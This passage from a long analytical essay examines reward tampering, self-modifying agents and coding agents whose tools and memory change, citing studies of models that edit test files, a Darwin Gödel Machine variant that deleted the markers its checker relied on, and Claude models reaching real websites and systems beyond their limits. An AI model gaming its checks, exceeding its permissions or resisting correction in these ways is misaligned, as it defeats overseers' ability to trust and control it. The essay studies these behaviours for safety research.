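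Siding with the grader isn't tampering, since the model doesn't alter the grader, but the two may be related. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. In the coding-style test, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version Redwood had trained. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

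These results give some support to Cohen's side of the argument, because they show that a model can form beliefs about what earns reward and act on them against its developers' wishes. They also complicate the idea that an agent has whatever goal its designers choose. A designer could start with a goal that doesn't mention the agent, such as "write a working program", and train a model that pursues "do whatever my grader rewards" instead. That second goal does refer to the agent, because nobody can apply it without knowing which process scores this particular model.

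### Missing motivation or causal access

Kiefer's diagnosis is different, and closer to the idea that only self-maintaining systems have intrinsic goals. In *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025), Kiefer argues that we should expect reward hacking from a system with no motivation of its own. In a living thing, thought and bodily processes are inseparable, so random variation in the body affects what the organism wants and can lead it to revise even its basic drives. A digital computer has to suppress such variation to run its program correctly, which leaves the program's objective fixed from outside. According to Kiefer, a pure reward maximizer therefore has "no possible grounds" for doing anything other than hacking its reward.

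Demski and Garrabrant's version of the embedded view attributes reward tampering to the agent's position in its environment. On this view, a reward maximizer tampers because it can causally affect its scorer, regardless of what the agent is made of.

The self-grading experiment favors the embedded view. On Kiefer's account, the models lacked real motivation in all three conditions. This lack therefore can't explain why they inflated their grades more when the grades set their reward. It could explain only why nothing restrained them once they had control.

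Even an organism that maintains itself can tamper with its reward if given the means. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and let them trigger the current. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, the rats quickly became addicted to pressing the button and even forgot to eat and sleep. People with electrodes in their brains have behaved similarly. A rat produces its own cells, regulates its own temperature and normally looks for food before it starves, so it meets the autopoietic tradition's requirements for intrinsic goals.

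Kiefer knows about the human cases and calls such addiction pathological. This is a fair way to judge the behavior, because a rat that stops eating fails by a standard that arguably belongs to the rat, whereas a program that sets its own reward to the maximum does exactly what its objective requires. But that standard didn't stop the rats. Kiefer claims only that living motivation prevents short-sighted reward hacking "as a rule", and for rats that may be true largely because their skulls normally keep the relevant circuits out of reach.

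Causal access isn't the whole explanation either. Many people could get addictive drugs but don't organize their lives around them, and the commercial agents in Gabor and colleagues' experiment had access to their test files but mostly left them alone. Cohen suggests in a follow-up essay that people have innate instincts that cancel the appeal of some shortcuts, such as chewing food and spitting it out when already full. If that guess is right, evolution protected people by giving them additional drives, which a designer might be able to copy without building something alive.

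Tampering seems to require both access to the scorer and a goal that a higher score would serve. The user can remove the access by running the tests on another machine, without changing the instruction "make the program pass its tests." The goal is harder to remove. If training has taught the agent to put its grader's score ahead of the user's wishes, it will still look for programs that pass the tests without doing what the user wants.

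## Self-modification

A coding agent can change its scorer by editing its test file, and it could change what it is trying to do by editing its own code or standing instructions. If goals are separate from the agents that pursue them, a goal should be able to stay fixed while its agent changes. Theorists have proved that this is possible under strict conditions, but today's agents that rewrite their own software don't meet them.

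### Three ways to judge a change

In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent agents will tend to protect their goals. An agent that wants to win at chess will win more games tomorrow if it still wants to win, so it has a reason not to rewrite that desire. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that its conclusion depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

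In their model, the agent makes two choices at each step: what to do in the world, and which utility function to use from the next step on. It can always keep the one it has. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future by the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent judges every future by its present utility function, but overlooks how a change to itself would affect its later actions.
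- A *realistic* agent judges every future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how a change would affect its later actions.

In one example, a program that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 in every situation, whether it wins or loses. A hedonistic agent would exploit the bug by typing a certain command.

The coding agent could face a similar choice. Suppose it gets a new program to fix in each session. Its utility is the share of tests that pass, which averages 0.6, and each session counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Suppose it can also replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome a value of 1. If it did, it would have no reason to write working code from the next session on, and its programs would pass only 10% of their tests.

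| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Replaces the goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.5 | Keeps the goal |

(As before, a value of 1 in every session adds up to 10.)

The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it might wreck itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues think that agents built on the standard model, in which actions never affect the agent itself, will typically be ignorant. They worry most about the hedonistic agent. Once every situation has a value of 1, its only goal may be to stay in operation and keep receiving that value, even if it started with a goal about chess, and it could be hard to stop.

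### The goal-preservation theorem

The main theorem concerns the realistic agent. Let Q₁(h, a) be the total utility, by the agent's original utility function, that it can expect after history h if it takes action a. Let π₁ be its original policy and π_t its policy at step t, after any changes it has made to itself. If π₁ was optimal, then at every later step

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

In words, the modified agent's action is worth exactly as much, by the original standard, as the action the original policy would have picked.

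The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would do worse after some possible observation. The agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability. Adopting the new policy would therefore lower its expected utility, so an optimal agent won't adopt it. The same reasoning applies at the next step.

The agent may still change itself, for example by rewriting its code to run faster, as long as it keeps choosing equally good actions. Hibbard had already shown that an agent never modifies itself if it would do so only for a strict gain. The newer theorem drops that condition, so it also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

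The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The original policy always picks the best available action.
- The agent knows what each modification will do to its later behavior.
- Its beliefs and utility function are *modification-independent*, meaning that they depend on what the agent does in the world and what it observes, but not on which changes it has made to itself.
- Nobody else changes the agent.

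It also covers only the situations the agent actually reaches. A modified policy might behave terribly in a situation that should never come up. Everitt and colleagues themselves call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by their original goal, since these agents are defined as maximizing it.

The theorem requires something close to independence of statement, since "every test passes" is modification-independent and "make the tests pass without changing yourself" is not. It doesn't require independence of mechanism. The agent can overwrite its goal at any time, but it leaves the goal alone because the goal gives it a reason to.

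That stability has drawbacks. As with current-RF optimization, an agent with the wrong goal will resist correction. An agent built to refine its goal by learning what people value has a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also switch off any exploration its designers built in, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

### Modifications that weaken or end the agent

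An agent can keep its goal and still give up the abilities that serve it. In a 2011 paper on self-modification and mortality, Orseau and Ring let the environment read the agent's code. They asked which kinds of agent would accept a "Simpleton Gambit", an offer of high utility in exchange for making themselves stupid.

Suppose the coding agent's goal is to collect reward, honest work yields 0.6 per session, and the environment will give 1 per session to an agent that replaces its planning code with a single fixed action. An agent that foresees this and judges the change by its present goal will make it. It keeps its goal in the sense that it collects more reward than before, but it can no longer plan. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming modification-independence, which fails here because the environment responds to the change itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports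 Orseau and Ring's related result that agents whose choices nobody can predict may earn more reward than deterministic ones.

A modification can also be fatal. One of Everitt and colleagues' examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. But every history in their model goes on forever, so no modification can end the agent. Negative rewards can make AIXI seek death. Martin and colleagues conclude from this that a designer could build an agent that wants to die, and that it would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself toward superintelligence. They concede that such an agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a considerable challenge.

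### Small errors that grow

No real agent always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to the theorem if the agent is only nearly optimal. They define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best one. If γ is the factor by which each step counts less than the one before, they show that after self-modification the expected loss at step t can be as large as about

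min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1−γ) )

The second term is the most that any agent could lose, since utility is between 0 and 1 at each step. The first term grows exponentially with t because a loss of δ at step t counts today as γ^(t−1) × δ, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε today tolerates much larger errors later.

With γ = 0.9 again, perfect work forever is worth 10, and we let ε be 0.1, or 1% of that. Suppose the agent works perfectly for 44 sessions and then modifies itself so that it never accomplishes anything again. Valued from the first session, the loss is 10 × 0.9^44, or about 0.097, which is within the tolerance, but valued from session 45 it is the full 10. With γ = 0.5 and the same 1% tolerance, the agent could make this change after only 7 sessions.

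If an agent couldn't modify itself and stayed within 0.1 of the best choice in every situation, it would still be within 0.1 in session 45. Self-modification removes this guarantee because the agent can hand control to a successor that doesn't meet the same standard.

Tětek and colleagues found that if an agent optimizes perfectly, its loss doesn't grow over time, even if its beliefs or utility function are slightly wrong or it doesn't look far enough ahead. For example, if its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, it never loses more than 0.2. Such an agent preserves its slightly wrong goal for the same reason that a realistic agent preserves a correct one.

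These are worst cases, and the mathematics doesn't imply that a typical agent will drift this badly. The model also lets the agent make any change at any time, leaves out people who could correct it, and treats self-modifications as a special kind of action, separate from actions in the world. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not even be possible to define what counts as a self-modification for an embedded agent, because no clear line separates the agent from its environment. For example, it is unclear whether a change to the coding agent's memory file is a self-modification.

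### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's proposal for a program that can rewrite all its own code, is close to the realistic agent. It makes a change only after proving that the change is useful by its present utility function. Almost nobody can prove this about a change to a real AI system. Even adding a testing tool may help one coding agent and confuse another.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with experiments. They began with one simple coding agent, which had a language model with frozen weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Their program then repeated a loop:

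1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. The parent's records from a coding benchmark go to a language model, which proposes an improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on the benchmark, starting with 10 tasks and adding more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

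After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%. It had acquired finer editing tools, and it now made several attempts and chose the best. Most of this improvement was real, since the new harness also helped a model the loop had never used. With that model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to use the loop to fix a fault. When the model's input got very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using any tool. It might report that all tests had passed when it hadn't run them. To detect this, the agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, a checker flagged the text as an imitated tool call.

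One variant reduced the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, although the model still invented tool results. This variant had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checker had nothing to find.

The researchers had hidden the checker from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the checker was visible. But the checker relied on markers that the agent's own code produced, so hiding it wasn't enough to give the goal independence of mechanism.

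### An audit of five systems

That variant might have been a rare accident. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for similar changes in the published records of five systems. They define harness tampering broadly, to include edits that raise a score without improving the agent, such as overwriting a recorded accuracy with 1.0, and edits that break rules about access, record-keeping or completeness.

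One of the systems, HyperAgents, extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents can't change the researcher-written procedure that decides what to improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let each agent rewrite that procedure too, and some agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a tool for tracking their scores. A fifth system, ScientistOne, doesn't evolve its own harness, but its agents can change the workspace they share.

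| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings still present in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some of these edits appeared in the first ten iterations and remained at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. A variant that scores well passes on all its code to its descendants, including any tampering.

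The numbers depend on the accuracy of the auditor, a language model called GPT 5.6 Luna. Wang and colleagues tested it by planting pairs of edits in real records, one tampered and one harmless, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. Luna found 74.9% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. It probably missed some real cases, but it may also have raised many false alarms, because the 6.3% applies to each planted edit, while the table counts whole iterations, which can contain many edits. If an iteration had ten harmless edits and Luna judged each independently at that error rate, it would have a 48% chance of flagging at least one. Ordinary edits may be easier to judge than planted ones that resemble tampering, so the true false-alarm rate could be much lower. The ranking of the systems and the lasting edits are more informative than the exact percentages.

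Not every finding is a case of cheating. Nearly half of the findings for AFlow concern whether the records credit a result to the right source. For HyperAgents, 59% concern evaluation, although Zhang and colleagues say that a hyperagent can't alter the outer process that scores and selects it. So some of those findings may be about the agent's own measurements, which wouldn't affect its official score.

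### What the score leaves out

A self-improving agent can also get worse in ways that an audit for tampering would not find. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents before and after they improved themselves by retraining the model, adding to memory, creating tools or rearranging the workflow.

In one test, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and saved summaries of the strategies that worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the summaries in its input, it refused 54.4%. The model's weights were the same in both cases.

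In another case, AFlow spent 20 iterations improving a workflow for simple programming problems, and the system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked harmless because it just made three attempts and chose among them. But the selection step favored detailed answers, and when the request was for malicious software, the most detailed answer was often the most harmful. AFlow had the lowest tampering rate in Wang and colleagues' audit, so a system that seldom tampers with its scorer can still lose something its developers wanted.

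The other two routes had similar problems. Models that trained on data they had generated themselves became gradually less safe, even when the data contained nothing harmful. Agents that made a tool for one task and reused it in a more sensitive one behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. That figure has no baseline, so it shows that reusing tools is risky but not that the agents became less safe.

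Shao and colleagues tried some simple remedies, which helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety reminder to AFlow's selection step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%.

Nobody asked these systems to become less careful. Refusing harmful requests simply wasn't part of the score, so nothing in the process protected it.

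### Why the theorem doesn't cover these systems

The goal-preservation theorem is about an agent that consults its present goal before each change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent writes the code for its successor, but a separate program decides whether the successor survives, based on its benchmark score. If a parent's instructions include "do not change the markers" and its successor changes them anyway, the program still keeps the successor as long as the successor runs, can edit code and scores well.

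The theorem's other assumptions fail too. A language model doesn't always pick the best action or know what its edits will do. Modification-independence fails most clearly in the case of the missing markers, where a change to the agent's own code raised its score but left the fault in its work. Tětek and colleagues' results don't strictly apply either, because they also concern agents that choose their successors by expected utility. So there is no guarantee for language models, and no known limit on how fast they drift.

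One could instead count the whole system as the agent, including the archive, the benchmark and the program that selects. The agent's goal is then to find code that scores well. Because the benchmark is fixed, this goal never changes, and the theorem isn't needed to preserve it. On this view, the variant with the perfect score succeeded by the system's own standard, which was itself mistaken. Kenton and colleagues' causal test gives some support to this boundary, since training processes usually pass the test.

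Both descriptions fit the same run. Whether the goal changed depends on whose goal is meant, and specifying that requires a boundary. The designers wanted a model that doesn't invent tool results, and that goal needs no boundary and stayed the same throughout.

The selection program also keeps the score fixed, but researchers may let agents modify it. Zhang and colleagues have preliminary results from letting hyperagents change how parents are chosen, and they suggest opening the evaluation process to modification as well. The earlier paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine mentions the opposite idea, an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which moves further away from fixed stages of testing by rewriting its own tools while it works on a task.

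### What an organism keeps

A cell also changes nearly all its parts, while keeping what Maturana and Varela call its organization. The comparison with self-modifying agents depends on what stays the same and what keeps it that way:

| System | What changes | What stays the same | What keeps it the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic agent | Potentially all its code | How good its actions are by its original goal | Its own choices |
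| Darwin Gödel Machine | The harness | The model's weights, the benchmark and the rules of selection | The researchers, who put these out of the agents' reach |
| Cell | Its molecules | Its organization | Its own processes of repair |

The realistic agent maintains its own standard, as a cell maintains its own organization. But someone could write down the agent's standard and give it to a different agent, whereas nobody can describe a cell's organization without describing the cell.

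The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles a line of descent more than a single organism. Zhang and colleagues also compare it to evolution, which tries mutations without checking them in advance and keeps what works. A line of descent can lose any trait that selection doesn't favor. Some birds that settled on islands without predators lost the ability to fly, and AFlow's workflow lost much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The ability to edit code survives in the archive because the program discards any agent without it, much as selection removes organisms that can't reproduce.

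An organism that loses its organization dies, so it can't go on to pursue a different goal. An agent with an assigned goal lacks this safeguard because its survival doesn't depend on doing what its designers wanted. For example, the variant that stopped writing markers had failed at its task, but it ran normally and had the highest score in the archive.

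## Agents whose tools and memory change during deployment

Researchers built the Darwin Gödel Machine to change its own harness. Ordinary coding agents also change during a job, by finding new tools, writing notes and starting other agents. An agent's abilities and tendencies can shift while the model's weights and the user's instruction stay the same.

### What changes while an agent runs

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Six of them fix their list of tools at the start. OpenAI's Codex CLI rebuilds its list before every call to the model, so the model may gain a tool from one step to the next. The model can also search for more tools and request wider permissions during a session.

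Five of the 13 agents can start other agents. In Codex CLI, the model decides when to start one, what to assign it and when to collect the result, within a limit on how deeply agents can be nested. If the user's coding agent starts three helpers, the $50 budget pays for all four, and "the agent" could mean either the model that received the instruction or the whole group.

Many harnesses also load skills, which are documents that explain how to do a certain kind of task. The harness adds a skill to the model's input when its description matches the job. People usually write skills, but *Phronix* (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes its own skills and tools as it works, storing what it learns outside the model's weights. The agent produced between 7.6 and 30.8 of them per task on average without being asked, and fewer than two when the one it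 needed already existed. With access to these stored skills and tools, two cheaper models went from solving 29% and 27% of a set of software problems to 91% and 87%. The system is meant for tasks that recur, so much of this gain may come from reusing earlier solutions.

### The memory file

The coding agent's memory file is the simplest case of a moving boundary between agent and environment. Suppose that on Monday the agent finds that the date tests fail unless it first sets the server's time zone, and it writes this in its memory file. At that point the file is part of the environment, and writing to it is an action like any other. On Tuesday the harness puts the note into the model's input before the work begins, where it works as one of the agent's instructions, and the agent sets the time zone first.

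Let f(m, x) be the command the model gives when the memory file contains m and the session so far contains x. Monday's note changes m to m′, so Tuesday's commands come from f(m′, x). There are two ways to describe this:

- **The file belongs to the environment.** The agent's policy is f, which never changed. On Tuesday the agent observed something new.
- **The file belongs to the agent.** Its policy was f(m, ·) and is now f(m′, ·). On Monday the agent modified itself.

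The commands are the same under both descriptions, so whether Monday's note breaks the earlier rule against the agent changing itself still depends on where the user draws the boundary between the agent and its environment.

Rombaut found that the coding agents Cline and Gemini CLI both give the model a tool for writing lasting notes. In later sessions, the harness loads these notes into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input. Codex CLI instead uses a background process to extract memories from past sessions, so the model doesn't decide what to keep.

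Cline and Gemini CLI store the notes with the project's code, so if a colleague downloads the project and runs the same agent, that copy may load them too. Cline also reads instruction files written for competing tools. One agent's note can therefore end up among another agent's instructions, as can a line added by anyone else who can edit the project.

### More tools, same instruction

A new tool adds to the set of actions an agent can take. Let A be the old set and A⁺ the larger one. Let Π(A) be all the policies that use only actions in A, and let U(π) measure how well policy π satisfies the instruction. If the old actions still work as before, every policy in Π(A) is also in Π(A⁺), so

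max U(π) over Π(A⁺) ≥ max U(π) over Π(A)

The best available result, by the instruction's standard, stays the same or improves. But the policy that achieves it may be new and may be worse in some way that U doesn't measure.

Suppose the user types, "Add up last week's sales as fast as you can." The agent can read the backup files, which takes 40 minutes, or wait for a colleague to send the figures, which takes 60. It then gains a tool that queries the shop's live database in 5 minutes.

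- Without the tool: the smaller of 40 and 60 is 40, so it reads the backup files.
- With the tool: the smallest of 40, 60 and 5 is 5, so it queries the live database.

If the query slows the shop's website for customers, the user may well be annoyed. The instruction didn't mention the website because the agent had no way to affect it when the user wrote the instruction.

This goal can still be stated independently of the agent's environment, but how well it captures what the user wants depends on what the agent can do. People leave most of their wishes out of an instruction, and this often causes no problem because the recipient has few ways to violate them. Each new tool can give the agent a way to violate a wish the user left unstated.

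### When extra parts make an agent worse

The inequality applies to the best possible policy, which a real model may not find. Tool descriptions also take up space in the model's input. Devarajan and colleagues found that the descriptions of about 1,150 learned tools added roughly 95,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to every request. Their system now hides the individual tools behind a small menu once there are more than 64.

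In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common components: planning, tool use, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-reflection. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.233 out of 1 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components. On school mathematics problems, the best combination had three components and got 43% right, compared with 24% for all five and 22% for tool use alone.

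Liu reports that in every setting, at least one smaller combination of components matched or beat the full set. With 31 smaller combinations to compare, at least one will often beat the full set by chance, so this result is weaker than it sounds. The result for tool use alone is better supported, since Liu repeated that comparison ten times with different random seeds and tool use alone scored higher in eight. The full set's disadvantage was smaller for a 70-billion-parameter model, and the configurations Liu tried with Claude Haiku 4.5 performed almost equally. Components that hinder a small model may make little difference to a strong one.

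Most of the effects were additive, although the paper emphasizes interference. On the document questions, a formula that gives each component a fixed bonus or penalty accounted for about 92% of the variation in scores among the 32 combinations. For example, planning usually lowered the score regardless of which other components were present.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers were debating whether a notebook can be part of a person's mind long before software agents kept notes. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and uses to record what he learns. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she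 recalled it, because the notebook serves the same function for him as memory does for her. They see no reason to deny that a process is thinking when part of it happens outside the head, if it would count as thinking inside the head.

"The Extended Mind" also describes a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street. Because he walks to 51st Street, the paper attributes a different belief to him. Two copies of the coding agent with the same weights but different memory files are in much the same position.

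Four features make Otto's notebook a good candidate for part of his mind. An agent's memory file has some of them:

| Feature of Otto's notebook | The coding agent's memory file |
|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes, if the harness loads it in every session. Less clearly if the harness loads only notes that seem to match the task |
| The information is easy to get at | Yes, while it fits in the model's input |
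| He automatically endorses what he reads | Partly. In Shao and colleagues' tests, telling an agent to treat its memories as references made them somewhat less influential |
| He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is there | Roughly, if the agent wrote the note after checking it. No, if a colleague or an attacker added it |

The last row leaves aside whether a model consciously endorses anything. Clark and Chalmers doubt that the fourth feature is necessary, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and give no definite answer. This is a practical problem for an AI agent. Without the fourth feature, a line planted by an attacker is as much the agent's own as a line it wrote, and affects its behavior in the same way.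 Anyone deciding whether to trust the agent needs to know where each note came from.

In the best-known objection to the extended mind, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that being coupled to a mind doesn't make something part of it. A nerve drives a muscle but isn't part of the muscle. Zed Adams and Maher reply in *Cognitive Spread* that nobody infers that something is part of a mind just because it is coupled to one. Defenders of the extended mind claim that Otto and his notebook form a larger system, and that the notebook belongs to it because it does the job of a memory.

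Adams and Maher concede that coupling isn't enough. A bungee jumper and the cord move as one system, yet none of the jumper's thinking happens in the cord. They suggest that the larger system must work with meanings and take responsibility for getting them right, which involves a kind of self-criticism. A coding agent does something like this when it checks an old note against the current code and corrects the note, though it's doubtful that the agent takes responsibility for anything.

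Critics also say that marks on paper mean something only because people give them meaning, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. This may distinguish Otto's brain from his notebook, but it is a weaker reason to distinguish an agent's weights from its memory file, since someone who thinks the file's meaning comes from people can say the same about weights trained on human writing. The objection could show that a coding agent has no mind, but not that the agent consists only of its weights. Predicting what the agent will do doesn't require settling whether it has a mind, because the file affects its commands either way.

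### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

An agent may also read what other agents have written. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

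Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups had the same weights and the same rule against cheating.

The label explains part of the difference. When the file included a later line about an audit reversing the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. With no teammates' work to read, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told in one sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Agents seem to have treated acceptance as evidence of what the people in charge would permit. If so, their goal may not have changed much, but their view of what the instruction ruled out did.

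But permission explains only part of this, because the cheat also showed agents a method that worked. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

Cheating spread from a single planted cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors and nobody labeled any of the work as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

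The habit of cheating carried over less through written notes than within a single conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This is somewhat reassuring about memory files, at least when the notes come from one short programming job.

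Most of the experiments used one model, GPT 5.6 Luna, and every task had a faulty test that only a cheat could pass. Several other models also followed their teammates, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The effect of a shared record on an agent therefore depends on the model.

### Tests that reached the real world

A harness's list of tools can understate what an agent can do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. For example, it submitted a form it should not have, or worked around a restriction. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal effects. In some cases, Claude used an outside web service to get around a limit in one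 of its tools. The tool had not changed, but by combining it with the rest of the internet, Claude could do more than the tool's designers had planned.

People can also be wrong about where the boundary is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An instruction to break into a practice target is reasonable in an isolated simulation but dangerous when the agent can reach real systems.

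### Testing the whole system or fixing its boundary

One response is to specify and test the whole deployed system, including its weights, harness, tools, skills, memory and permissions. This would catch problems that a test of the model alone would miss because they appear only when these parts are combined. Vaid similarly recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work.

Testing is difficult because there are so many possible systems. Twenty optional tools allow about a million combinations (2²⁰), and the memory file can contain anything. Testers could check one component at a time if the components' effects added up, as they mostly did in Liu's study. But Liu measured correct answers, and effects on rule-breaking may not add up in the same way. In one of Vaid's experiments, after an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no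 label, and 82% cheated when it was labeled "accepted". A tester who tried the warning only with unlabeled work would have greatly overestimated its effectiveness.

A test also goes out of date as soon as the agent writes a note that affects its later behavior. Sometimes nobody can test the whole system. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent, systems in which several organizations share agreed rules, and open settings with no central authority, such as the public internet. An organization can inspect everything its agents interact with only in the first kind of system.

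The other response is to fix the boundary with permissions, so that the agent can't acquire new abilities whatever it does. Rombaut found little agreement about how to do this. Five of the 13 agents run commands in a container, while three run them on the user's machine with no isolation. Codex CLI uses the operating system to restrict file and network access. It also has a second language model score the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and blocks calls that score above 80. Cline lets users approve individual kinds of command or turn approval off.

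Permissions don't control how an agent uses the access it has. An agent with permission to query the live database can slow the website without breaking any rule. Permissions can also be incomplete. OpenCode's planning sub-agent mostly can't use the file-editing tools, but it can run shell commands, which can usually edit files too. Where the model can ask for more access, as in Codex CLI, the limit is only as reliable as the person or program that answers the request. Finally, permissions have to work as intended, and those in the misconfigured security tests did not. Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

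Restricting permissions can make testing more manageable, though. If the user fixes the tool list, makes the memory file read-only and forbids sub-agents, the deployed system stays much closer to the one that passed its tests. But the agent can then no longer learn from its work, which is where Devarajan and colleagues found their large gains. As a compromise, the user can let the agent write notes but have someone approve them before later sessions load them. This seems worth the trouble for a single coding agent, since its notes are short and a bad one can affect every later session.

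Developers also have to choose a unit when they report on safety. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview names the model as the subject of its analysis, but it describes the threat as a model "with access to powerful affordances within an organization", which includes tools and permissions. Anthropic also published a system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of that card, some tests ran the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. The card also reports that monitoring of the model in use caught sub-agents gaining extra permissions in less than 0.01% of completions.

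A completion is a single output from the model, and a long job can take hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and completions were independent, a job of 500 would have about a 5% chance of at least one such event. A user deciding whether to leave the coding agent running overnight needs the figure for the whole job, with the harness and memory file the agent will actually use.

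## AI systems that maintain themselves

The coding agent can gain new tools and rewrite its notes, but it shuts down when the user stops paying for its server. Jessica Taylor, who helped develop reflective oracles at MIRI, argued in 2017 that alignment becomes a different problem once a system no longer needs people to keep it running.

### Self-sustaining systems and tools

Taylor calls a system autopoietic if it can maintain itself and expand, using the resources it gains to gain more. A group of people on an island who can survive for a long time and develop technology would qualify. So would an economy of robots that repair themselves, build more robots and gather resources. A car wouldn't, nor would a moon base that depends on supplies from Earth. The Internet can't produce or maintain itself either, but it extends what people do. Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis requires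 a boundary but not growth.

Taylor thinks engineers can build systems like the Internet without settling what is good, because people still decide how to use them. A self-sustaining AI that does its own thinking can't rely on people to make those decisions. To make it both good and extremely useful, its designers would have to answer the question of what is good in the form of a particular computer program. Taylor expects much the same difficulty if the system gets a little human guidance, say less than a million hours (about what 500 people work in a year).

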